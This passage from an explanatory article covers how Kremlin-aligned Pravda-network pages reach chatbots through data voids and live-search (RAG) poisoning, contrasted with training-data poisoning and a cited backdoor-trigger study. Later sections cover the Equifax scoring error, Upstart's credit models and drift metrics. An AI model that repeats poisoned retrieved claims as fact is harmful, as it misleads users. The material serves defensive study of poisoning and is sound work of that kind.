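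The highest figures come from questions that researchers chose because reliable sources had not covered the subject. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims found on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Many of those answers named the Russian source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 48%, or about a third of all its answers.

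Asking each question once would have given a misleading picture. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

### Training or live search

A chatbot can pick up a false claim in training or through live search. In training, a page containing the claim is one of billions of documents that shape the model's parameters. In live search, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot sends a query to a search engine when the user asks a question. It then writes an answer from some of the pages it gets back, without changing its parameters.

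Data poisoning, in the usual sense, covers only text that enters through training. The Demos report calls the manipulation of live search "RAG poisoning", and its co-author Carl Miller distinguishes this from attacks on training data in *AI Manipulation*. News coverage often confused the two. NewsGuard's report opens by claiming that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the same audit as evidence about training.

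Timing is one way to tell them apart. In NewsGuard's audit, a chatbot claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March, and no developer could have trained a model on the article and released it in two weeks. The same reasoning applies to a fake video from 20 October 2026 that accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported on 2 November that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had already repeated the video's claims.

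For older claims, a tester can ask the same model the same question with search switched on and off. If the false claim disappears when search is off, it came from the web pages. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be agreeing with a leading question. To tell these apart, the tester also needs to ask about made-up claims that nobody has published. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as ordinary users do, so their results can't show whether a claim came from search or training. A link to a page is good evidence that the chatbot found it through search, but a missing link proves little, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without producing citations.

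There is good evidence that the network's articles reached chatbots through live search, but the evidence that they did so through training is much weaker. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later count is about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages in one monthly crawl. Such a small share doesn't rule out an effect, because Alber and colleagues measured one when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens. But a page in Common Crawl may not end up in a particular model's training data, because developers filter the archive before they use it.

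DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without fine-tuning, had absorbed by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued the text word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model may still have learned claims from that site, since a model can learn a claim without memorising the article. The test could not cover the Pravda network itself, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

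DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the network's pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", and cites the 250-document study to support its concerns about training. The researchers in that study planted a trigger that almost never appears in clean text. Most of the network's claims about the war, however, compete with extensive ordinary reporting. The study is more comparable to the case of obscure claims that nobody has refuted.

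The most direct proof would come from training a model twice, once with the network's pages and once without, and comparing the answers. For a commercial model, only the developer has the data and computing power to do this. Outsiders can show that a chatbot repeats a claim and that the claim was in a public archive, but the claim also appears on the sites the network copies, so this doesn't show which source the model learned it from. No public evidence shows that the Pravda network has changed what a deployed model learned in training.

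### Cleaning the data or vetting the sources

Developers can remove the network's pages from their data before training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a model covering 34 European languages that they built at Tilde, a Latvian company. They deleted everything from blacklisted domains, including those of the Pravda network, but still found propaganda in the Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. A filter this broad probably also removes honest writing on those subjects.

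Cleaning the training data helps only models that have not yet been trained. DFRLab thinks the only way to fix a model that has already absorbed the material is to retrain it fully. That may be too pessimistic, since Graf and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted slant, especially in larger models.

With live search, a developer can block a site or rank it lower, and the change affects the next answer. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. NewsGuard had warned that blocking the network's domains would leave the original sources available and that new domains would keep appearing.

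Software that judges a page by its content would avoid this problem. *SWARM* (2026) is a dataset for building such software. It contains 2,183 search results in nine languages, which human annotators labelled by whether they supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. Alyukov and colleagues instead suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill data voids, where reliable pages are scarce, before false claims do. They also suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query leads to a data void. Some search engines already show users such warnings, but not consistently.

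## Wrong credit scores without an attacker: the Equifax coding error of 2022

Wrong data can also reach a model by accident. On 17 March 2022, Equifax, one of the three main credit reporting companies in the United States, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. For about three weeks afterwards, some of the scores Equifax sold to lenders were wrong.

Equifax keeps a file on each consumer that lists loans, credit cards and missed payments. Software turns the file into attributes, such as the number of accounts or the age of the oldest one, and a scoring model combines them into a single score. Scores from FICO, the best-known maker of these models, usually run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. Lenders use credit scores to decide whom to approve and how much interest to charge, and insurers use them to set premiums.

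### A date that stayed the same

Many attributes depend on the current date. An account opened in January 2019 was 38 months old in March 2022 and 39 months old in April. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the new code made some of these calculations use a fixed date instead. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" on the live server. The order doesn't include the fixed date or the reason for using it, but programmers often freeze the date in tests so that every run gives the same result.

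National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) names the number of credit enquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account as two of the wrong attributes. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. Equifax maintains that the error did not change the credit reports themselves.

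Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax. The company partly fixed the error on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April.

Lenders learned of the error about six weeks later. SharperLending's *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), a notice from the mortgage software company to its customers, is dated 19 May. The trade press reported the error on 27 May, when an industry source told National Mortgage Professional that Equifax was not notifying consumers. The wider public learned of it on 2 August, when the Wall Street Journal reported that millions of scores had been wrong (Fortune, 2022). That was four and a half months after the first wrong scores.

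### From the wrong date to a more expensive loan

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lender, buys its applicants' scores from Equifax. On 1 April 2022, Ruth applies for a two-year loan of $10,000. She opened her first account on 1 January 2019. In December 2020 she applied for five credit cards, and she has not applied for credit since.

Suppose also that the fixed date is 1 January 2021. Ruth's oldest account is 39 months old, but the server calculates 24. She has made no enquiries in the past month, but the server counts the five she made in December 2020. Both mistakes make her look riskier, and her score is 645 instead of 667.

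Larkfield charges 11% interest to people who score 660 or more and 14% to those between 640 and 659, and it declines everyone else. Ruth gets the loan at 14%, which costs her about $340 more over the two years than she would have paid at 11%. If her correct score had been 660, Larkfield would have declined her after the same 22-point drop.

Larkfield's model cannot detect the error, because 645 is an ordinary score. Many people have a two-year-old account and five recent enquiries, and the model has no information about how Equifax calculated the score. Ruth's credit report shows that she opened her account in January 2019. A program that recalculated the account's age from the report would find the contradiction, but lenders buy scores to avoid doing that work.

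The outcome of the loan won't show the error either. If Ruth repays, she will look like the many borrowers with a score of 645 who do, and if Larkfield had declined her, it would have no outcome to examine.

### How many scores changed, and how many people lost by it

Equifax told mortgage companies that about 88% of the scores from the affected server had not changed, according to National Mortgage Professional's source. Fewer than 9% had moved by up to 10 points, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Many scores may have stayed the same because scoring models often sort attributes into bands, so a wrong account age affects the score only if it falls in a different band from the correct age.

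The figures for people look very different depending on what they count:

| What changed | People |
|---|---|
| Any score or attribute that Equifax sent to a third party | about 4 million |
| Score fell by 10 points or more | more than 600,000 |
| Score moved by 25 points or more | fewer than 300,000 |
| Score fell by 25 points or more | 139,000 |

The first figure comes from the lawyers who sued Equifax on consumers' behalf. *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), published by DiCello Levitt, one of their firms, describes it as the number of people whose scores Equifax lowered. This overstates the harm, because the settlement covers anyone whose score or attribute differed at all, including people whose scores rose.

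Equifax (2022) gave only the third figure in its public statement of 2 August, and added, correctly, that a changed score does not necessarily mean a worse credit decision. A fall from 800 to 775 may make no difference, and US mortgage lenders usually get a score from all three companies and use the middle one. But the 25-point threshold leaves out people who lost more from a smaller change. At Larkfield, a fall from 661 to 659 hurts a borrower as much as Ruth's 22-point fall.

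The second and fourth figures, which the CFPB took from Equifax's own analysis, are the most useful because they count only falls in score. They still don't measure harm, because that would require each lender to apply the rules it was using at the time to the corrected scores. Equifax sent lenders updated scores and offered to reimburse those that compensated their customers. "Dozens of lenders and insurers" accepted, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. In a letter of 17 August 2022, Equifax was still promising to help the companies that resell its data complete their analysis of the effect on consumers.

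Equifax's and the CFPB's descriptions of the harm are closer than they sound. Equifax's initial analysis, quoted in Fortune, was that "only a small number" of the people whose scores had changed may have received a different decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Thousands would be a small share of 4 million, but it would still mean that many people paid too much for a loan.

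### The penalties and the class action

Equifax paid $485,000 to Pennsylvania in 2024 and agreed to pay $725,000 to New York in January 2025. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty that month, which also covered years of mishandling consumers' complaints about errors in their files. Equifax did not admit wrongdoing in any of these cases.

Consumers began suing in August 2022. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies like Equifax to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The plaintiffs argued that Equifax was reckless to rely on old systems and inadequate testing. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023) explains that the judge threw out a separate negligence claim because the plaintiffs could not show that Equifax owed them a duty of care under state law, but let the case continue.

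Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to settle the case, but it still denies breaking the law. It had also argued that damages for a wilful violation would be so large as to be unconstitutional, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers call the settlement the largest ever in a class action under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August and will consider final approval on 22 January 2027, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

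People have until 28 December 2026 to claim, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect each claimant to receive between $95 and $280, according to *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement* (Levine, 2026). The lawyers plan to ask for up to a third of the fund in fees, plus expenses. That would leave about $66 million before administrative costs, so their estimate implies that only about 6% to 17% of the 4 million will claim. Every claimant gets the same amount, so someone who can document that they lost a mortgage because of the error gets no more than someone whose score moved by one point.

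### Which checks would have caught it

Range and type rules reject impossible values, such as text in a number field or a negative account age. They would probably have missed most of these errors, because 24 months is a possible age. They might have caught the few negative ages calculated for people whose first account was newer than the fixed date, but some software turns negative ages into zeros. A check that the calculation used the current date would have caught the error on the first request.

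Developers can also check for training-serving mismatch, which occurs when the program that calculates an input for training and the one that calculates it in live use give different results. They save the values that the live system used, recalculate them from the same files with the training program, and compare the two sets. If the training program correctly measured each account's age from the date of the application, its values would have differed from the live server's. With 12% of scores wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one wrong score. The comparison finds nothing if both programs share the faulty code, and only Equifax can run it, except for attributes that a lender can calculate from a credit report.

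A replay test runs past cases through the old and new versions of the software. If an update is not supposed to change any scores, every difference is a fault. Equifax made a similar comparison after the error, between the scores it had sold and simulated scores from the corrected code. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which Equifax signed with consumers Sarah Hunter, Maurice Moore and Michael Rodela, bases eligibility to claim on that comparison.

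The same test before 17 March would very probably have revealed the error, if Equifax had set it up properly. Equifax would have had to test the exact software that was about to go live, because testing the intended version cannot detect test code added later. The test would also have had to use a different date from the one fixed in the faulty code, or the old and new versions would have produced identical results.

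In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of requests at first, say 1%, while the old version handles the rest. Equifax took five days to begin investigating, and a 1% release would have produced about a hundredth as many wrong scores in that time. But a staged release only limits the damage until somebody notices the error, and comparing average scores between the two groups would not have helped much. Even if every mortgage score that changed had gone down, the average would have fallen by only a point or two. Running both versions on the same requests and sending out only the old version's scores works better, because staff can compare the two results for each person.

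Alerts on sudden jumps in the scores, including those based on the population stability index, would have had the same trouble. Alerts on the attributes might have worked, depending on the fixed date. If it was 15 months in the past, as in Ruth's case, the average account would have appeared 15 months younger overnight. If it was 17 March, the error would have started at zero and grown by a day each day, without any jump.

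The CFPB and the Pennsylvania Attorney General concentrated on how Equifax approves changes. Both require an internal board to review changes that Equifax can reasonably expect to affect consumers' reports or scores. This review can miss a change that nobody expects to have such an effect, which may well be true of test code on a live server. The CFPB also requires Equifax to monitor the results of any change to its systems, which covers that gap better.

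### Telling an accident from an attack

It is impossible to tell from a wrong value alone whether anyone intended it. An attacker who wanted to make Ruth look riskier could have taken 15 months off the age of her account, and Larkfield would have received the same number. The error also began abruptly, and under the rule of thumb from the NSA and its partners, an abrupt change suggests an attack.

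An attack like this would have altered the inputs to already trained models, so strictly it would not have been data poisoning. But lenders often keep the attributes they buy and train later models on them. If a lender never replaced the wrong values from those three weeks, its developers could find a cluster of odd records years later, with no obvious sign of where they came from.

To tell an accidental error from tampering, the developers could first check when the wrong scores began and ended. An accidental error tends to begin with a software release and end with its repair, as this one did. It also tends to affect every lender that used the server, raising some scores and lowering others. Someone who tampers with data usually wants a particular result, so the changes are more likely to favour or harm particular people.

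They could also check whether one simple rule explains all the wrong values. In the Equifax case, recalculating the attributes with the same fixed date should reproduce the wrong values, and using the correct dates should fix them, because the underlying files were sound. If an attacker had altered the files, the correct values could be recalculated only from an unaltered copy, such as a backup, if one existed.

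This evidence makes an accident much more likely but doesn't prove it, since an employee could have planted the fixed date and produced the same scores. To rule that out, investigators need the records of who wrote, approved and installed the code. Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, called the error a mistake by the company's technology team, and the regulators treated it as a failure of procedure rather than sabotage.

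## Credit models when the economy changes: Upstart

Equifax's wrong scores came from faulty software. A credit model can also go wrong when every input is correct, because people with the same income and debts become more or less likely to repay than before. This happened in the United States during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, and it tested the models of Upstart, an online lender founded in 2012.

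Upstart's models estimate each applicant's risk, and more than 100 banks and credit unions use the estimates to make loans. According to Upstart (2026), more than 90% of the loans go through without human intervention by the company. The lenders usually keep the safer loans, while investors buy most of the riskier ones.

### After the stimulus payments stopped

In mid-2021, when many households had recently received government support, Upstart's borrowers were repaying on time and faster than usual. A year later, "almost every borrower" was underperforming, co-founder Paul Gu said on the company's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*. Because the change affected nearly every type of borrower, a riskier mix of applicants can't fully explain it. The relationship between applicants' data and repayment had also changed, which is called concept drift.

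Upstart's lending volume also fell by 14% in 2022, but that is much weaker evidence about its models, because even a perfectly calibrated model could have lost this business. Dave Girouard, the chief executive at the time, blamed the end of federal stimulus, the fastest interest rate rises in decades, and lenders that cut back or paused out of caution (Upstart, 2023). Only the first of these directly made borrowers less able to repay new loans. Higher interest rates lead investors to demand a higher return, which makes loan offers more expensive, so fewer borrowers accept them. A bank that pauses lending makes no loans, however good the model is.

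In an update on its credit performance, Upstart said that the loans its bank partners had made and kept from 2018 to 2021 were on course to meet or exceed their target returns. This was a forecast, and it covered only the safer loans. It also concerned returns, which can reach their target even when more people default than the model predicted, if interest from the other borrowers covers the losses.

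*Invisible Primes*, an outside study by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, found that Upstart's model predicted credit risk more accurately than traditional models, which would have rejected about a quarter of Upstart's borrowers with low credit scores. But a model can distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones better than other models do and still underestimate everyone's risk when economic conditions worsen.

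The credit rating agency KBRA rates bonds that are repaid from Upstart borrowers' loan payments. In a July 2021 deal, the safest class of bonds had a cushion against losses of 34.97%, and the riskiest of the three classes had 10.29%. In a deal KBRA rated in October 2024, the cushions were 45.50% and 20.50% (KBRA, 2024). We would expect larger cushions if investors and rating agencies had become more worried about defaults, but the increase may also reflect differences in the design of the deals.

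KBRA (2025) reviewed 16 Upstart deals in August 2025, upgrading 10 classes of bonds and leaving 11 unchanged. Every upgraded class had a larger cushion against losses than before. The bondholders were therefore well protected, but the models may still have mispredicted defaults, because a cushion exists to absorb losses that nobody predicted. To measure the models' errors in 2022, an outsider would need the predicted and actual defaults for each quarter's loans, including those sold to investors.

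### An index for the state of the economy

During 2022, Upstart upgraded its models to respond faster to economic changes, and in February 2023 it announced that it would publish a monthly measure of those changes, the Upstart Macro Index (UMI). Upstart (2026) defines the index as a multiple of the default rate in normal conditions. At 1.0, a group of borrowers defaults at the long-run average rate. At 1.5, the same group defaults 50% more often, so a default risk of 8% in normal times becomes 12%.

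To calculate the index, Upstart includes the calendar date as an input to its model. The model can then learn how repayment changed over time among otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart varies the date, holds everything else constant, and measures how much the predicted risk changes. The model also predicts the steps that lead to a default, such as a first missed payment. This saves time, because a default comes three to five months after the borrower first falls behind.

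The index is meant to correct the models' calibration. When it rises, the models predict higher losses on new loans, which raises interest rates and reduces approvals. Upstart therefore says an index above 1.0 doesn't mean its loans are underperforming. Lenders have a problem when the index rises after they make a loan. If the models used an index of 1.2 and it then stays at 1.5, about 25% more borrowers default than predicted (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

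The index has been above 1.0 since February 2022. It peaked at 1.68 in January 2024, long after the stimulus ended, and stood at 1.50 on 3 September 2026.

It is less certain that the index measures only the economy. When the model's other inputs don't explain a change over time, the method attributes that change to the economy. Suppose a competitor starts to attract Larkfield's most reliable applicants, and those who remain look the same on paper. Larkfield's default rate would rise, and so would an index like Upstart's, even in a stable economy. Upstart argues that its models use thousands of variables, which leaves less room for such hidden differences. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the index uses only Upstart's loans.

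The index was 1.46 in early June 2026, even though US unemployment in May was 4.3%, which is low by historical standards (Upstart, 2026). However, households were saving only 3.0% of their income. Upstart warns that the index may not apply to borrowers other than its own.

Upstart has also revised past index values. In February 2026, it changed how the index treats loans that lenders have partly written off and recalculated the earlier months (Upstart, 2026). In June, it lowered the April figure from 1.46 to 1.43 as more payments came in. Since July, Upstart has revised published figures only to correct errors or reflect a major upgrade. That makes it easier to compare later defaults with the assumptions used to price the loans.

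### The overreaction of 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, the index rose by almost 0.2 points before falling back. The models approved fewer people, raised some interest rates and reduced some loan amounts. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, while the number of applications reached its highest level in more than three years.

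Upstart made about 428,000 loans that quarter. At the previous quarter's rate, the same number of applications would have produced about 69,000 more. The models may not account for all of the difference. Girouard said no other factor was involved, but Gu, then the chief technology officer, said on the same call that the company's marketing had reached people a little less likely to get a loan.

In its written results, Upstart (2025) said its platform was "performing exactly as designed". That afternoon, Girouard told investors the model was "maybe overreacting". Both statements can be true, because a model designed to respond quickly to new data will also respond to some random variation.

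Gu partly blamed sampling error, meaning that Upstart's borrowers are only a sample of the population and their payments vary by chance. Chance alone seems unlikely to have moved the whole index that far. Upstart's borrowers had about 105,000 payments due each day, or roughly 3 million a month. If 2% of those payments newly fell behind, that would be 60,000 cases, and chance would usually change the total by less than 1%. But the models also track changes within groups, such as federal employees. In a group with 2,000 payments a month, the same 2% would be 40 cases, and a chance increase to 50 would be unremarkable. A model that based its prices on that number would overestimate the group's risk by 25%.

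Averaging several months of data reduces this error but slows the response. A three-month average cuts chance variation by about 40% but takes three months to fully reflect a sudden change. Gu said that Upstart had found ways to cut the measurement error by about half, and that it expected this to halve the unwanted monthly swings in lending.

It is still unclear whether the model was wrong. When an analyst suggested that it had given a false signal, Girouard replied that the company didn't know, and Gu said that with hindsight one could perhaps call it that. The fall in the index doesn't prove the model wrong, because risk may really have risen for two months. The performance of that quarter's loans would be better evidence. If far fewer borrowers defaulted than the models had predicted, the models overestimated their risk, though the data would still not include the people the models declined.

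American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's shares fell 14.8%. The company had arranged $2.9 billion of loans, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion. John Hecht of the investment bank Jefferies called the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Upstart's competitors may have been charging too little for the risk, so their growth doesn't prove that Upstart's models were wrong.

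Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, but that depends on who is harmed. When a model overreacts, applicants lose loans or pay more, and Upstart loses fees, which were about 6% below its own expectations that quarter. The banks and investors who funded the loans lose money when a model reacts too slowly.

### A shift that PSI detects and one that it misses

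Larkfield has no index of its own. It would probably begin with the population stability index, which compares how many applicants fall into each score band now and in a reference period:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a band's share of applicants in the reference period, a is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed adds nothing, and any rise or fall adds a positive amount.

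Suppose Larkfield divides its applicants into five bands of 20% each, from lowest risk to highest. Later, the same bands hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of applicants.

| Band | Reference share (e) | Current share (a) | Adds to PSI | Usual default rate | Doubled default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 8% | 16% |
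| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 22% | 44% |
| Total, or average at the reference shares | 100% | 100% | 0.135 | 10% | 20% |

PSI is about 0.135. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 is stable and one over 0.2 or 0.25 is a large change, so this shift would be worth checking. But the model may still be working perfectly. If borrowers in each band still default at their usual rate, the new mix raises the overall default rate from 10% to 12.4%, as the model predicts.

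Now suppose the shares stay at 20% but the default rate doubles in every band. PSI is 0 because it doesn't measure defaults. The model still predicts a 10% default rate, but the real rate is 20%, so Larkfield is losing money on loans it believes are profitable.

AUC would not reveal the problem either. If we count borrowers in the same band as ties, AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.74, so the model appears better. The riskiest band now contains far fewer people who repay, which makes defaulters and repayers slightly easier to tell apart.

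### Other checks, and how long they take

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers without dividing them into bands. For every possible score, it calculates the share of applicants at or below that score in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. In the example with the changed mix, the three lowest-risk bands contained 60% of applicants before and 45% afterwards. That 15-percentage-point difference is the largest at any band edge.

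The test then asks whether chance could explain a difference of that size. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold for two large groups of n and m applicants is approximately:

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the threshold is 6.1 percentage points, so the test detects the change. With 100 in each group, the threshold is 19 points, and the test misses the change. With 100,000, the threshold is 0.6 points, so the test would flag differences too small to matter.

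*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) shows that the test can find many harmless changes. The paper compares earlier card transactions with four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed significantly, but a fraud model trained on the earlier transactions showed no significant decline in AUC in any later period.

In a classifier-based comparison, developers train a second model to tell old records from new ones, using all the inputs together. If the model does no better than guessing on records it wasn't trained on, the comparison has found no difference between the periods. This method can detect changes in how inputs combine. For example, young applicants and large loans may each be as common as before, but young applicants may now be the ones asking for the large loans.

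Ozechi extended the method to look for concept drift. He first trained a classifier to identify which period a transaction came from using the inputs alone, then added whether the transaction was fraudulent. If the link between inputs and fraud had changed, this extra information should have made the classifier more accurate. Accuracy stayed at about 68% to 70%. But only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even if the link had changed, the effect on overall accuracy might have been small.

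To find the doubled default rate, Larkfield has to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. A calibration check does this for each band of predicted risk. If a band has 500 loans with an average predicted risk of 8%, about 40 should default, and 80 would be a clear warning.

| Check | What Larkfield needs | Earliest useful result | Finds the doubled default rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, KS test or classifier on the inputs | Enough new applications | Days or weeks | No |
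| Early missed payments compared with the expected number | The first few payments on new loans | A few months | Probably |
| Errors and calibration on final outcomes | Loans old enough to have defaulted or repaid | Two years | Yes |

Upstart's index relies on early missed payments, a compromise that can mislead if borrowers fall behind and then catch up more often than before, or if those who used to default late begin to default early.

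Even a real decline in a model's results may come from the lender's own decisions. Credit analysts also use "KS" to mean the largest difference between the score distributions of borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. A fall in this number often prompts a bank to investigate. If one of Larkfield's funders stops buying loans to the safest applicants, Larkfield makes fewer of those loans. The remaining borrowers are more alike, so the model separates them less well, even though neither the model nor the borrowers' behaviour has changed.

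*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed order of checks. The bank first repeatedly resamples its data to see whether chance could explain the fall. It then reweights the older loans so that their mix of products matches the current one, and does the same for borrowers' characteristics. If either adjustment explains the fall, the model may not need replacing. Only the unexplained part of the fall suggests that the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. That part also includes the effect of anything the bank failed to adjust for, so it justifies further investigation but doesn't prove concept drift.

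### Thirty false alarms in thirty days

Checks on the inputs are fast, but they can produce so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often false alarms occur when nothing has changed. Singh drew a random batch for each of 30 days from about 30,000 records in Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 inputs such as age. Because every batch came from the same records as the reference data, every alarm was false. Singh repeated the experiment five times for each batch size.

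Singh set PSI to use ten bands and to raise an alarm above 0.2. These are the average numbers of days with a false alarm:

| Records per day | PSI | KS test | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The reason for PSI's poor results is that it adds up differences between shares, and small batches differ from the reference by chance. When the differences are small, ln(a / e) is close to (a − e) / e, so PSI is close to the sum of (a − e)² / e. With k bands, n new records and a much larger reference set, chance alone gives that sum an average of:

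(k − 1) / n

For ten bands and 50 records, this is 9/50, or 0.18, which is almost at the alarm threshold before anything has changed. For 200 records it is 0.045. Monitoring 14 inputs makes false alarms more likely if a high value on any one of them raises an alarm. Bands with very few records can also raise PSI sharply.

A lender as large as Upstart, with more than 20,000 applications a day, would not have this problem across all its applications, but it could still have it within small groups, such as applicants from one state. Larkfield could wait until it has several hundred applications, but if it receives 20 a day, collecting 300 would take 15 days.

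Singh also tested whether the methods could detect real changes by gradually adding up to 20 years to people's ages. For the strongest shift, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and the classifier did so on up to 46%.

Singh used one dataset with artificial drift in a single input, so the figure of 200 records is not a general rule. Unlike random batches, real loan applications also vary by weekday and season, so a lender might get more false alarms than Singh did.

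Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many of them, substantially reduced false alarms. This is doubtful, because his detailed results are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. The uncorrected KS results are also suspiciously low. A test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days for a single input, but he reports at most 0.4. The PSI results don't depend on the Bonferroni correction.

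### Whether retraining helps

When a lender confirms that its model is out of date, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on newer loans. The best evidence for this is *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, which compared several ways of maintaining a model on loans issued from 2010 to 2018. Recalibration here means adjusting the predicted percentages without changing how the model ranks borrowers. Instability is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUC and calibration error.

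| Maintenance from 2010 to 2018 | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 |
| Retraining every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 |
| One retraining and two recalibrations, prompted by drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 |

Yearly retraining improved both ranking and calibration. A single retraining achieved more than half of that gain in AUC, but the researchers chose its thresholds using results from the same nine years, which makes it look better than it would have in practice. Yearly recalibration reduced the average error but made the results less stable. The researchers suspect that each adjustment partly followed the previous year's random variation, which resembles Upstart's explanation of its own model in 2025. With only nine years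 of data, the uncertainty ranges for instability overlap, so the differences in stability may be due to chance.

The study also gave its models information that a real lender would not have had. To recalibrate for 2015, it used the final outcomes of loans from 2014, but nobody could know in January 2015 whether a loan made the month before would default. A real lender would have had to use older loans or guess from early payments, and would probably have gained less from recalibrating.

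Retraining doesn't always help this much. Shoeibi and colleagues also trained new models on LendingClub's 2016 loans and compared them with their 2013 models on the same test cases. The differences in AUC were below 0.02, so the old models ranked borrowers almost as well as the new ones. A constant adjustment corrected most of the old models' calibration error without the work of replacing them.

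Ozechi's results on fraud are mixed too. He trained a type of model that flags unusual transactions without learning from past fraud cases. He measured it with F1, a score that is high only if the model finds most of the fraud and most of its alerts are correct. The retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% better than the unchanged one, but all of their scores fell by 24% to 30% from the first later period to the last. Part of the advantage came from information that no operator could have had, since the best result for the first period came from a model trained on data from the third.

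Retraining can also make a model worse, for example when the newest data describe conditions that are about to end. A lender that retrained in mid-2021 would have used records from a period when government support enabled even risky borrowers to repay. Its new model would have predicted fewer defaults than the old one just as that support ended. Keeping some loans from earlier downturns in the training data reduces this risk, though it also slows the model's adjustment to lasting changes.

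Incomplete outcomes cause a similar error. Suppose half of Larkfield's defaults come in the second year of a loan. If the developers include loans only a year old and count everyone who hasn't yet defaulted as having repaid, a true default rate of 10% on those loans looks like 5%.

Retraining can turn a temporary fault, such as Equifax's, into a lasting one, so developers should find out why the data changed before they retrain. They also need to check anything that depended on the old model, including explanations of its decisions. Ozechi found that explanations produced for the old model described the retrained model's decisions less accurately than new explanations did.

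### What US regulators expect of banks

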